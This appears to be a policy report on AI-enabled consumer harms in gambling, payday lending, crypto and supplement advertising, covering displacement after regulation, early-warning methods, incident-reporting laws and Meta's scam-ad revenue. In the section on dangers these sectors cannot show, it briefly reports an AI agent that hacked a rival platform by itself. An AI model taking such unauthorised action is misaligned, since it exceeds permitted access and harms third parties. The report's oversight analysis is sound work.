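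The effects across borders are more modest. Hanna (2010) found that the same law led American multinationals to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent, but not disproportionately in developing countries. Levinson and Taylor (2008) studied 130 industries' trade with Canada and Mexico and attributed about 10 percent of the average industry's growth in trade to the cost of pollution rules. Eskeland and Harrison (2003) found almost no evidence that lax rules drew foreign investment to polluting industries in four developing countries.

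Part of the disagreement comes from method. A country with many polluting factories may adopt strict rules because of them, so a comparison of countries at one moment can make strict rules appear to attract pollution. Levinson and Taylor showed that such problems hide the effect of strict rules, which emerges when researchers follow the same industries over time. The cost of moving also matters, because a company can build its next plant in a neighbouring county far more easily than abroad, and pollution control is usually a small part of its total costs.

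One of these studies, Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022), measured harm directly. After the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air in 2009, more used car batteries went to Mexico for recycling, and babies born close to Mexican recycling plants became more likely to have a low birth weight than those born slightly farther away.

AI-made advertising should move toward lighter oversight more readily than factories do, since videos are cheap to make and a seller can change products or websites within days. A state-licensed casino or a hospital insurer with a network of doctors is harder to move. If the comparison holds, lighter rules should strongly attract fake testimonials but only weakly attract scoring by licensed businesses.

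### Which versions of the claim survive

The timing claim does not hold in general. Banks and telecommunications companies used uplift models before gambling companies did, fraudsters were using voice impersonation to obtain ordinary bank transfers by 2019, and the dispute over insurers' algorithms began before the wave of AI doctors. The claim may still hold for particular uses, but nobody has searched each sector equally hard and compared when each use first appeared.

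The claim that AI causes harm at a higher rate in weakly governed sectors is untested. The best evidence for it is that complaints to the FBI mention AI more often in crypto cases than in others, but differences in what victims notice could explain this. The cases better fit the claim that harm is more frequent where a particular use of AI escapes oversight, whatever the industry. This second claim also accounts for the insurers and chatbots, which the first explains poorly. But it was drawn from these same cases, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

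Of the four claims, the causal one has the strongest support, although nearly all of it is indirect. The mortgage and pollution studies make it likely that lighter oversight attracts some activity, and how much depends on how easily the activity can move. Only the battery study connects this movement to harm. A stricter, enforced rule would probably reduce a harmful use of AI where it applies, but we can't reasonably predict by how much.

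The predictive claim remains open, because the incident databases do not record which harms later spread from one sector to another.

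## How to use these sectors as early warning

A regulator can use weakly governed sectors as early warning without showing that they predict harm in general. It is enough if one harmful technique, such as the deepfake endorsement, tends to reach a particular sector before it reaches others. An early-warning site is a sector that someone watches because they expect harms seen there to reach other sectors later. It must meet three conditions:

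- The harm appears there early enough for people elsewhere to prepare.
- Outsiders can see it there while it is still new.
- It later spreads by a known route, such as shared software, an advertising platform or employees who change jobs.

Without a known route, a regulator cannot tell which sector to warn, and an earlier date may be a coincidence.

### Where three techniques went

The table lists well-publicised cases, which may not be the first ones.

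| Technique | Early cases | Later cases |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake endorsement | Elon Musk for BitVex, a fake crypto platform (May 2022) | The actor Tom Hanks for a dental plan (October 2023); over 1,000 health videos (March to May 2024) |
| Voice cloning | A chief executive's voice, to obtain a bank transfer (2019) | Relatives' voices in calls to families (FTC warning, March 2023); President Biden's voice in calls to New Hampshire voters (January 2024) |
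| Targeting by predicted response | Marketing research (1999); Barack Obama's re-election campaign (2012) | Software that matched casino incentives to predicted losses (2019); the DraftKings model (2023) |

Deepfake endorsements come closest to meeting the three conditions. A regulator who noticed the Musk video would have had about 16 months before the Hanks advertisement and nearly two years before the wave of health videos. It is also plausible that the technique spread from one to the next, since the same social media platforms carried all of them. But it passed from one group of fraudsters to another. The crypto scams were therefore a warning about what fraudsters would sell next, not about licensed drug makers, which are not known to have used fake doctors.

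Voice cloning would have escaped anyone who watched only the four sectors, since its best-known early case involved an ordinary bank transfer.

Loss-based targeting went the other way, from mainstream advertising into gambling. Radcliffe and Surry described uplift modelling in 1999, so gambling regulators would have had two decades of warning if they had watched ordinary marketing. DraftKings and FanDuel both opened prediction markets in December 2025. If they use the same staff and models there as in gambling, loss-based targeting could reach customers whom state gambling rules do not protect, although nobody has documented this.

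One success in three is not a success rate, because these techniques are here for being famous.

### Thin oversight means thin reporting

The sectors where harmful uses should appear early are the hardest to observe. A bank has compliance staff, outside examiners and a duty to report suspicious payments, while a supplement seller on TikTok may have none of these. Incident databases do not solve this problem because, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, they contain only what somebody has published or volunteered.

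*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) notes that companies may be unable to detect harms spread thinly across many people. Only the people affected can report them. Even in generative AI cloud services, which run automated monitoring, one study it cites found that people reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Gamblers are less likely to notice and report a harm, because a bonus chosen by a model looks like any other bonus.

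Mature high-risk industries also collect reports of near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing this with AI. In the four sectors, near misses would include a deepfake advertisement that a platform rejected and a payment that a bank stopped. Gatekeepers such as platforms and banks already hold these records, which do not depend on a victim noticing anything.

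### What the existing data can show

Consumer complaints cover every sector, but few victims complain. Anderson (2021), an economist at the FTC, found that only 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau. At that rate, 50 complaints represent about 1,000 victims. If a news story doubled the share of victims who complain, the number of complaints would rise as much as if fraud had doubled. New techniques will be harder to spot because of the CFPB's decision to stop publishing borrowers' written accounts, which might describe them.

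Supplement companies must tell the FDA about serious reactions that customers report to them. The Government Accountability Office (2013) counted 6,307 reports to the agency about supplements from 2008 to 2011, or about 1,600 a year. Geller and colleagues (2015) estimated that supplements caused about 23,000 emergency department visits a year in the United States. Not every visit meets the legal definition of a serious reaction, but the gap between visits and reports is still very large. Regulators can use these reports to find contaminated products, but seldom to find fake doctors.

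Blockchains record payments almost immediately, and no victim has to come forward. But these records reveal AI use only when a scammer pays a known AI seller, as in the Chainalysis comparison. Scammers' wallets also take time to identify, so the latest month's total is too low at first. A regulator should compare monthly totals measured after the same delay, for example 90 days.

Licensed gambling companies file regular returns, and states use these to publish total bets, revenue and sometimes the value of promotional bets. These totals don't show who received the bonuses. Two more figures would help a great deal: the share of bonus money that goes to the 5 percent of customers who lose the most, and the share of bonus recipients who later exclude themselves from gambling.

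Test purchases avoid most of these problems, because a journalist or regulator can run the same test on a payday lender and a bank. Their weakness is sample size. If none of n randomly chosen tests finds the harmful practice, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95 percent confidence level, which is 10 percent for 30 tests and 1 percent for 300. Viewing 300 advertisements costs little, but repeating ProPublica's DraftKings test 30 times, with the same losses, would cost $300,000.

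### How much a cluster should change the estimate

Suppose a regulator sees a cluster of cases in one sector. The chance that the technique will cause wider harm depends on how often clusters came before such harm in the past, and how often they came to nothing. By Bayes' theorem,

P(wider harm | cluster) = h × p / (h × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the chance before seeing the cluster, h is the hit rate (the share of spreading techniques that first formed a cluster) and f is the false alarm rate (the share of other techniques that also formed one).

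The invented figures below follow 200 techniques for 18 months, with p = 10 percent, h = 60 percent and f = 15 percent.

| Invented figures | Caused wider harm | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster in the watched sector | 12 | 27 | 39 |
| No cluster | 8 | 153 | 161 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

A cluster raises the chance of wider harm from 10 percent to 12/39, or about 31 percent. The regulator should take a cluster seriously, although more than two in three would be false alarms. Without a cluster, the chance falls to 8/161, or about 5 percent.

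If reporting is so thin that only a third of the clusters come to light, the regulator sees four clusters that lead to wider harm and nine that do not. The chance of wider harm after a visible cluster is still 4/13, or 31 percent. But the chance when no cluster is visible rises to 16/187, or about 9 percent, which is close to the 10 percent the regulator would assume with no information. Thin reporting therefore makes the absence of visible clusters almost uninformative, but it doesn't weaken the warning from a cluster that is visible. This holds only if harms that spread are as likely to be reported as harms that don't, which could be false if, for example, journalists prefer stories about celebrities.

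A cluster in a second sector would raise the chance from 31 to 64 percent if it were independent of the first. It seldom is, because the same advertising platform or newspaper investigation can produce both.

### Who must report AI incidents

*Article 73* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days, or within ten days after a death and two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists creating "an early warning system" among the purposes of this reporting.

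The duty has formally applied since August 2, 2026, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026). But the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed most of the chapter on high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The postponed rules include the test for whether a system is high-risk, so the duty may bind hardly anyone until those rules apply.

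The high-risk list includes models that assess a person's creditworthiness, which would cover automated payday loans, but it leaves out AI-made advertisements and gambling bonuses. Even for loans, a serious incident means harm that has already happened, such as injury, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights law, so repeat borrowing might not qualify.

A small lender that buys its model is a deployer, not a provider. The AI Act requires deployers to tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents, but that requirement has been postponed. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that deployers matter because they adapt models for the settings where harm occurs, yet they are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. Developers do not know how customers will use their models.

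A separate EU code of practice partly addresses this for general-purpose models. Companies that sign it must look for serious incidents in media reports and incident databases, and give users and other firms a way to report them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California's law took effect in January 2026 and New York's takes effect in January 2027, according to KPMG. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For less powerful models, reports are "encouraged, but not required"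 under California's statute, as published by CounselStack.

These three laws do not apply to a supplement seller, payday lender or casino that uses someone else's model. They would not cover most fraud either. New York's definition of catastrophic risk can include theft by an AI system without meaningful human oversight, but only if a single incident causes more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The average crypto complaint to the FBI in 2025 involved about $63,000, so roughly 16,000 of them would have to count as one incident to reach the $1 billion threshold.

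Other regulators will learn little from the reports. New York exempts them from its public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Starting in 2027, California will publish a summary, but Johnson (2025) reports that the summary will not identify the models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own.

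### A warning system for frontier AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes an early-warning system for the most advanced AI, modelled on the bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. It would monitor the systems that AI developers use inside their own companies. Mehta chose these systems because the most capable models often run there first and few rules apply to them. The same reasoning makes weakly governed sectors attractive as warning sites.

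The proposal has two layers. In Layer A, "finders" such as company test teams and independent researchers send reports to a government coordinator. The coordinator ranks them by severity and passes them to groups of "defenders", who have agreed in advance what to do about each type of threat. Layer B sets safety requirements that grow with the risk a model poses. One of its three measures is Effective Compute-at-Risk:

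ECAR = C × A × R

where C is the computing power used in training, A is the system's autonomy and R is its reach. A and R run from 0 to 1. The other two measures track how many hours experts have spent testing the model, and how consistently it behaves safely under pressure.

Layer A would transfer well to consumer harms. The coordinator would raise an alarm when, for example, the same method of defeating safeguards works at two or more companies within one reporting period. A consumer regulator could do the same when one fake doctor appears in two sectors. Mehta also suggests practice exercises that measure how long a report takes to reach someone who can act. A consumer agency could run these with invented complaints.

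Layer B would not transfer, because its measure, ECAR, would rate the face-swapping tool used to create thousands of fake doctors as almost harmless. In an invented example, an advanced model with C = 1,000, A = 0.9 and R = 0.2 has an ECAR of 180. A face-swapping tool with C = 1 and A = 0.1 scores only 0.1, even if its reach (R) is at the maximum of 1.

Finders are also much easier to organise at a few large AI companies than among thousands of anonymous sellers. Even at those companies, Mehta's plan would begin as a voluntary pilot, because neither of the two US agencies it relies on has the power to demand reports.

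### Dangers that these sectors cannot show

Consumer markets reveal techniques that are cheap, profitable and common. The gravest dangers from AI may be none of these.

A government that uses AI to attack a power grid has no reason to try the method on supplement buyers first. Crypto is a partial exception, because North Korea steals it for revenue. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Analysts can learn something about a state's hacking skills from such thefts, but little about its plans for other targets.

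Biological misuse offers even less to observe. It has no small commercial version that would produce a cluster of complaints, and the first case could be a catastrophe. Evidence would have to come from tests of what models can do, AI companies' records of dangerous requests, and firms that sell synthetic DNA.

Loss of control of an advanced system would most likely appear first where such systems run with broad permissions. Reed and colleagues cite a July 2026 report in *The Times* that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself. A year with few harmful uses of AI in gambling or payday lending is no evidence that another such event is unlikely.

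Warnings about these dangers should not wait for harm to accumulate. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) proposes alerting others before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the risk and its consequences.

### A procedure for regulators

A regulator should act on a warning when P × B > C, where P is the chance of wider harm, B is the loss that acting would prevent if the harm spread, and C is the cost of acting. The threshold for P is therefore C/B. The costs and losses below are invented, and each regulator would need to estimate its own.

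| Action | Cost (C) | Loss prevented (B) | Act if P is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask platforms and firms for data | $100,000 | $2 million | 5% |
| Warn the public and other regulators | $1 million | $5 million | 20% |
| Inspect firms in the sector at risk | $3 million | $6 million | 50% |

After the cluster in the earlier example, P is 31 percent. The regulator would request data and issue a warning, but would not yet start inspections. The full procedure has six steps:

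1. Define the technique in writing, and name the watched sector, the sector at risk and the expected route between them.
2. Run the same test in both sectors every month, such as viewing 300 randomly chosen advertisements.
3. Declare a cluster when at least ten confirmed cases from three unconnected sellers appear within 90 days. Require two kinds of evidence, such as complaints and test purchases. These numbers are a starting point that nobody has tested.
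4. Update P with the hit and false alarm rates from past cases. Until enough cases exist, use a range of plausible rates and check whether the recommended action changes.
5. Take every action whose threshold P exceeds. If a single case involves a death or serious injury, or has already appeared in the sector at risk, investigate immediately without waiting for a cluster.
6. After 18 months, record whether the technique spread. Do the same for techniques that never formed a cluster, since the hit rate is impossible to calculate without them.

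## How to close a regulatory gap, and where the activity goes next

A regulator that confirms a harmful use of AI has to work out why it was possible. If a rule already covers the use, the regulator can enforce that rule. If not, the authorities can write a rule for AI in that sector, require firms to hold a licence, or give customers a right to sue. They can also put duties on gatekeepers, such as the advertising platforms and payment companies that sellers depend on.

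| Instrument | Main cost | Example of its speed | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce an existing rule | Investigators' time | The FDA sent more than 60 letters about drug advertising in one day | Nobody can find the seller or collect the fine |
| Write an AI-specific rule | Compliance work for honest firms | The FTC took almost two years to adopt its rule on fake testimonials | The definition of AI is too narrow or too broad |
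| License firms | Fees, paperwork and fewer new firms | The EU took almost six years from proposing its crypto rules to ending the last grace period | Offenders operate without a licence or under another label |
| Allow lawsuits | Legal fees on both sides | The Sky Betting ruling came in 2025, about marketing mostly from 2017 to 2019 | Losses are too small, or the contract requires arbitration |
| Put duties on gatekeepers | Checks on every advertiser or merchant | Meta could verify all advertisers in a country within six weeks | The gatekeeper checks too little, or shuts out lawful firms |

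New rules can take so long to come into force that a government changes its mind. Lenders did not have to comply with the CFPB's 2017 payday rule until 2025, and by then the agency had decided not to prioritise it. A licence gives a regulator more immediate power over a firm that wants to stay in business, as DraftKings found in Louisiana.

Lawsuits cost the public little, and a fixed payment per violation makes it worthwhile to sue over small losses. Illinois lets people claim at least $1,000 from a company that unlawfully collects their face or fingerprint data, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case. Businesses complained that technical violations could ruin them, and in 2024 the state largely limited each person to a single payment.

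How a regulator can close a gap depends above all on whether it can identify the firm. A licensed casino or lender has an address and a licence it could lose, so a licence condition can change how it uses a model. Sellers who advertise with fake doctors often have neither, so the authorities have to work through the companies that carry their advertisements and process their payments.

### What Meta knew about scam advertising

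Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, where many of the fake doctors and crypto schemes reached their victims. In November 2025 Reuters published an investigation based on internal Meta documents, collected with its follow-ups in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to the documents, Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10 percent of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning ones with clear signs of fraud, and that it earned about $7 billion a year from them.

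Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems estimated at least a 95 percent chance of fraud. An advertiser with an estimated 90 percent chance could stay but had to pay more in the auctions for advertising space. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the higher prices were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue.

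Stone called the 10 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he declined to give a corrected figure. He said the documents presented a selective view and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months.

The deterrence formula fits Meta's position well. Staff expected penalties of up to $1 billion, while the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. Verifying every advertiser's identity would cost roughly $2 billion, and Meta could also lose up to 4.8 percent of its total revenue by blocking advertisers, or about $7.9 billion a year based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. According to the documents, Meta chose to accept universal verification only where lawmakers required it. Stone denied that the company acts only when forced.

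In 2024 Taiwan ordered large platforms to verify all advertisers, and regulators told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta estimated that advertisements breaking its rules brought in about $342 million a year in Taiwan, so 1,900 fines would have cancelled out a year of that revenue. Its staff concluded that leaving Taiwan would be cheaper than disobeying, and the company complied.

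Taiwan's government says investment scam advertisements then fell by 96 percent. Meta's own tests in markets with verification rules found that verification immediately cut scam advertisements by up to 29 percent. Taiwan also introduced its own AI scanner and a website where citizens report fraud, so verification alone probably achieved much less than 96 percent.

Advertisements for scams and other banned content made up 19 percent of Meta's revenue from Chinese advertisers in 2024. A special enforcement team cut that share to 9 percent in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team and let in new advertising agencies, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16 percent. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the team was always temporary and that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg did not order its closure. Other changes at Meta could have contributed to the fall and rise, but they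 are still better evidence that oversight reduces abuse than any comparison of sectors.

Meta's AI tools also suggested ways to make the fraud more persuasive. The Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz placed test advertisements that promised a 10 percent weekly return. Meta's software generated ten variants, some with AI-generated people, and suggested the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Horwitz declined the suggestions. The advertising system did not let him target Taiwan or Singapore, both of which require verification.

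### The lawsuits against Meta

The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, citing the Reuters reporting, and Santa Clara County in California followed in May 2026. On October 22, 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam advertising, according to *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026). The state wants penalties for each violation, repayment to consumers and an order that Meta address the problem. Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in the past year.

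Meta's main legal defense in such cases is Section 230, a US law that generally protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. The Consumer Federation of America argues that the law does not give Meta "sweeping immunity" over scam advertisements, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). Rhode Island accuses Meta of helping to create the advertisements as well as profiting from them. The accusation that Meta helped create them probably matters because Section 230 does not protect content that a platform helps to create, and a court could decide that this includes AI-written variants of advertisements.

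If courts accept the shield, Congress would have to change the law before anyone could hold platforms liable for most scam advertisements. Three Meta users who lost money to crypto schemes are also testing the question in a lawsuit they filed in September 2026 (MediaPost, *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams*, 2026).

### Payment companies and app stores

Payment companies can stop a seller even when nobody knows who the seller is. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko and colleagues (2011) bought goods advertised in spam emails and traced the payments. A few banks handled the payments for 95 percent of the spam-advertised drugs, counterfeit goods and software they studied. A seller can register a new website in minutes, but finding another bank that will accept its card payments takes much longer.

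Cryptocurrency weakens this form of control. Horwitz used it to pay the agencies that set up his test accounts, and scammers can ask their victims to pay with it too.

Payment refusal can also harm lawful firms. In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, which investigated banks that processed payments for suspected fraudsters, including some payday lenders. Lenders complained that banks had closed the accounts of legal businesses to avoid trouble, and the department ended the programme in 2017. Written rules on which payments to refuse, with a right of appeal for merchants, would reduce this risk.

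Google and Apple cap the annual rate on loans offered through apps in their stores, which federal law does not let the CFPB do. Since 2019 Google has barred personal loan apps in the United States that charge 36 percent or more, and Apple has a similar cap. Both companies also ban loans that the customer must repay in full within 60 days. A typical two-week payday loan breaks both the rate cap and the repayment rule.

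Lenders excluded from the app stores can still use their own websites. Cash-advance apps can also remain in the stores if their tips and express fees don't count as interest. Apple requires gambling apps to be licensed wherever customers use them, which keeps most offshore casinos out of its store but not off the web. The app stores can change these rules at any time, and lenders they exclude can't appeal to a regulator.

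### What AI providers forbid

OpenAI's usage policy of March 2023 banned activity with a "high risk of economic harm", including gambling, payday lending, multi-level marketing and automated decisions on who qualifies for credit. The ban was unusual because it covered whole industries, whether or not a particular use did any harm.

The text has since narrowed. The January 2024 version barred developers from facilitating "real money gambling or payday lending". The October 2025 version still forbids real-money gambling but no longer mentions payday lending. It bans automating high-stakes credit decisions without human review, so a payday lender whose employees review those decisions seems to have more freedom than it did in 2023.

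Anthropic's September 2025 policy forbids promoting or facilitating payday loans and similar high-interest lending that exploits vulnerable people. It also bans exploiting people because of their age, disability or economic situation, which could cover a bonus aimed at an addicted gambler.

Google's December 2024 policy names neither industry, but it forbids scams and deliberately misleading claims of expertise in health or finance. A video of an AI-made doctor recommending supplements would break that rule, even if it didn't show a real doctor's face. The policy would not necessarily forbid the Rosabella video, made partly with Google's Veo 3, because a presenter does not always claim to be an expert.

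An AI provider can stop an advertisement earlier than a platform can, by refusing to produce it. But the provider often sees only a script or a face and has to guess how the customer will use it. Fraudsters can also switch to models that run on their own computers. Providers' policies don't apply to predictive models that companies build themselves. DraftKings trained its casino model on its own customer records, so no chatbot company could have refused to supply it.

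### A sum for displacement

Displacement is the movement of an activity to another product, firm or country after a rule tightens. The net benefit of a rule is

net gain = R − M × k

where R is the harm that disappears from the regulated market and M is the part of it whose activity moves elsewhere. The factor k is the amount of harm that activity does in its new place, compared with the old one.

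Suppose a rule cuts harm in one place by 100 units, but the activity responsible for 40 of those units moves elsewhere. If it is equally harmful there, k is 1 and the net reduction in harm is 60 units.

| Harm after moving, compared with before (k) | Net gain |
|---|---|
| Half as much | 80 |
| The same | 60 |
| Twice as much | 20 |
| 2.5 times as much | 0 |
| Three times as much | −20 |

M has to measure the share of harm, not the share of customers. If 10 percent of gamblers leave for illegal sites, but those gamblers had suffered 40 percent of the harm, M is 40.

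Meta measured displacement after Taiwan's rule took effect. Its system showed the blocked advertisements more often to users in other countries, and Meta recovered much of the lost revenue. Reuters quotes an internal document on this rerouting: "This would go for harm as well." A Taiwanese official would see the full reduction at home, but some of the harm had moved to countries without a verification rule. Meta staff concluded that only global verification would prevent this.

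### What borrowers did after payday bans

The best evidence on displacement comes from payday lending, because American states changed their laws at different times. *Consumer Borrowing after Payday Loan Bans* (Bhutta, Goldin and Homonoff, 2016) found that bans reduced payday borrowing, but that people turned to other expensive credit, such as pawnshop loans, rather than to ordinary bank loans or credit cards.

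*Restricting Consumer Credit Access* (Zinman, 2010) compares payday borrowers in Oregon and neighbouring Washington, surveyed before and after Oregon capped rates in 2007. Oregon's borrowers took out fewer payday loans after the cap, but many seem to have overdrawn their bank accounts or paid bills late instead, and their finances were more likely to get worse. The survey covered only the first months after the cap, so it cannot show whether people adjusted later.

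*Payday Lending in America* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2012) was more favourable, estimating that in states with strict laws, only five of every 100 would-be borrowers got payday loans online or elsewhere. This is consistent with the pawnshop study, because Pew did not count other kinds of credit.

M is therefore small if it covers only illegal or online payday loans and larger if it includes everything borrowers used instead. The value of k is also uncertain, because for some borrowers the substitute may do less harm than the original loan. A customer who defaults on a pawnshop loan loses the pawned item but owes nothing more, whereas a payday loan can lead to months of fees and calls from debt collectors.

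### Partner banks and tribal lenders

Lenders can also keep offering essentially the same loans by having a bank issue them. Federal law lets a bank charge customers in other states the interest rate that its home state allows. A lender can therefore arrange for a bank in a state without a cap, such as Utah, to issue the loans. The lender still advertises them and runs the approval model, and it soon buys most of the debt from the bank. A borrower in a state with a 36 percent cap then pays a much higher rate.

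States can respond by deciding who the real lender is based on who bears the loan's risk and earns its profit. Illinois, for example, can treat a company as the lender if it has the main economic interest in the loan. Banks object that such laws make it harder to sell ordinary loans, because a buyer can't be sure which state's rate limit applies.

Other lenders work with Native American tribes, because states generally cannot sue a tribe without its consent. Some tribes run their own lending businesses, but in other cases an outside company does almost everything. Scott Tucker, a Kansas businessman, paid tribes about 1 percent of revenue to claim that they owned his payday lending operation. In 2018 a federal judge sentenced him to more than 16 years in prison.

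The case also shows how enforcement can fail after the authorities win. The FTC obtained a judgment of about $1.3 billion against Tucker and his companies. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the law the agency had used did not let courts award such money. The FTC kept its other powers but lost its quickest way to recover victims' losses.

### Sports bets as financial contracts

Prediction markets may be the largest current case of relabelling in gambling, or they may be an innovation in finance, and courts disagree about which. Customers of companies such as Kalshi buy contracts on future events. For example, a contract that pays $1 if a team wins might cost 60 cents. Kalshi says its contracts are swaps, a type of derivative that only the CFTC can regulate. States say that a contract on a football game is a bet and requires a gambling licence.

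The appeals courts disagree. In August 2026 one sided with Nevada and held that trading these contracts is gambling (CBS News, *Court hands U.S. states a win in fight over who regulates*, 2026). On November 17 another refused, 2–1, to stop Maryland from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi (Raymond, *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market*, 2026). The two judges in the majority gave different reasons, and the third agreed with Kalshi that the contracts are swaps. Three appeals courts have now ruled against the company, and one has ruled that New Jersey cannot regulate it.

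The Maryland ruling concerned a temporary order and did not end the case. Kalshi's critics and supporters had already filed three requests for the Supreme Court to settle the question by early November. Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, expects the Court to step in.

The federal government supports companies such as Kalshi that offer event contracts. *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in October the CFTC removed licensed sportsbooks from its definition of a swap and proposed to add event contracts to it. If courts accept this, a wager on the same game would be gambling in one app and a federally regulated investment in another. The CFTC also sued Utah to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. A day later, Utah prosecutors charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies.

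The outcome affects what state rules on AI can achieve. If the states lose, a company might have to stop tailoring bonuses in its sportsbook but could continue in its prediction market. New York's proposal already excludes prediction markets. Customers might lose less per bet there, because an exchange earns fees on trades and does not need the customer to lose. But the company still earns more when people trade more often, and Vladeck notes that Kalshi sometimes takes part in the trades itself. Nobody has published a comparison that would give k.

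### Do strict rules feed black markets?

The gambling industry argues that strict rules push customers to illegal sites, which offer no protection. In Britain, the argument is mainly about financial checks on people who lose large amounts. In *Minister agrees to meet Peers after renewed concerns about affordability checks*, the Conservative peer Nick Herbert reports telling the House of Lords that such checks "will drive more customers to the illegal market". The argument has some logic, since the checks most affect the customers who want to spend the most.

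The Netherlands offers the strongest evidence that closing a regulatory gap can push activity to illegal providers. In October 2024 the Dutch gambling regulator began requiring operators to check the finances of customers whose net deposits pass €700 a month, or €300 for young adults. The regulator later estimated that more than nine in ten online players used only legal sites, but that about half the money went to illegal ones. This implies that the players who use illegal sites are few and spend heavily, which is the worst case when weighing the harm a rule prevents against the harm it moves elsewhere. It is unclear how much of this the checks caused, because the Netherlands also raised its gambling tax in January 2025 and illegal revenue is hard to measure.

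The British evidence is weaker. The accounting firm PwC estimated in 2021 that the number of people using unlicensed gambling sites had more than doubled in about two years, to 460,000. The Betting and Gaming Council, the industry's trade body, paid for the research. The increase came before the current financial checks, so those checks cannot have caused it.

Norway's experience suggests that closing a gap does not always push people to substitutes. Norway removed all slot machines from public places in 2007 and later introduced state-run machines with strict limits. Lund (2009) found that people gambled less after the removal and saw no sign of large-scale switching to other games. Online casinos were less developed then, and gambling on a phone is a much easier substitute today. In 2017, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed its price cap on payday loans and found no evidence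 that people who had been refused loans were turning to illegal moneylenders.

These results suggest that a rule displaces more activity when the substitute is one click away and the rule mainly affects heavy users. Online gambling meets both conditions, so regulators should take the industry's warning seriously there. The warning is a weaker argument against limits on AI-tailored bonuses than against deposit limits, because a customer who reaches a deposit limit has a reason to look for another site, while one who never receives a bonus may not notice its absence.

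Illegal sites also need gatekeepers, and British advertising law leaves a gap. The government confirmed in March 2026 that advertising unlicensed gambling is not in itself an offence, according to Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2026). The offence is advertising unlawful gambling, and whether gambling is unlawful depends on whether people in Britain can use the site. A foreign casino can therefore sponsor an English football club as long as it blocks British customers. House of Lords Library (2026) reports that the government has set up a taskforce on illegal gambling and is consulting on a ban on such advertising and sponsorship.

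Some British politicians think the black market has become an excuse for inaction. A parliamentary group on gambling reform said in April 2026 that illegal advertising needs attention, but "not at the expense of taking action on licensed operators", according to SBC News (2026). In September, the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (2026), which also considered displacement to illegal sites, recommended a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising. The committee expects a ban to reduce demand and therefore the number of people with gambling problems.

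A regulator can estimate M for its own market if it starts collecting data before a rule takes effect. Banks could report total monthly payments to known illegal sites, separately for customers above and below the new limit. If payments rose only among customers above the limit, the rule would be the likely cause. Bank records would miss gamblers who pay in crypto, so the regulator would also need to survey customers who had left the licensed sites.

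## Whether to regulate uses or model capabilities

Most of the measures aimed at fake doctors, payday lenders and casinos are use-based rules, which regulate what an AI system is used for, whatever the underlying model. Capability-based rules apply to a model because of what it can do or how much computing power was used to train it. If AI does most of its harm through gaps in oversight, governments might do better to close those gaps than to supervise the most powerful models, depending on which harms they want to prevent.

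### The case for regulating uses

The main evidence comes from *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of cases in the AI Incident Database. Hoffmann derived six ways in which AI leads to harm from a non-random set of more than 200 incidents that her research centre, CSET, had already examined. Three are intentional: people build a system to do harm, misuse an ordinary one, or attack one. The other three are errors by the AI, failures of the humans supervising it, and "integration harm", in which a system works as designed but does damage in its setting. For example, Starbucks' scheduling software predicted how busy each store would be and left employees with unpredictable hours.

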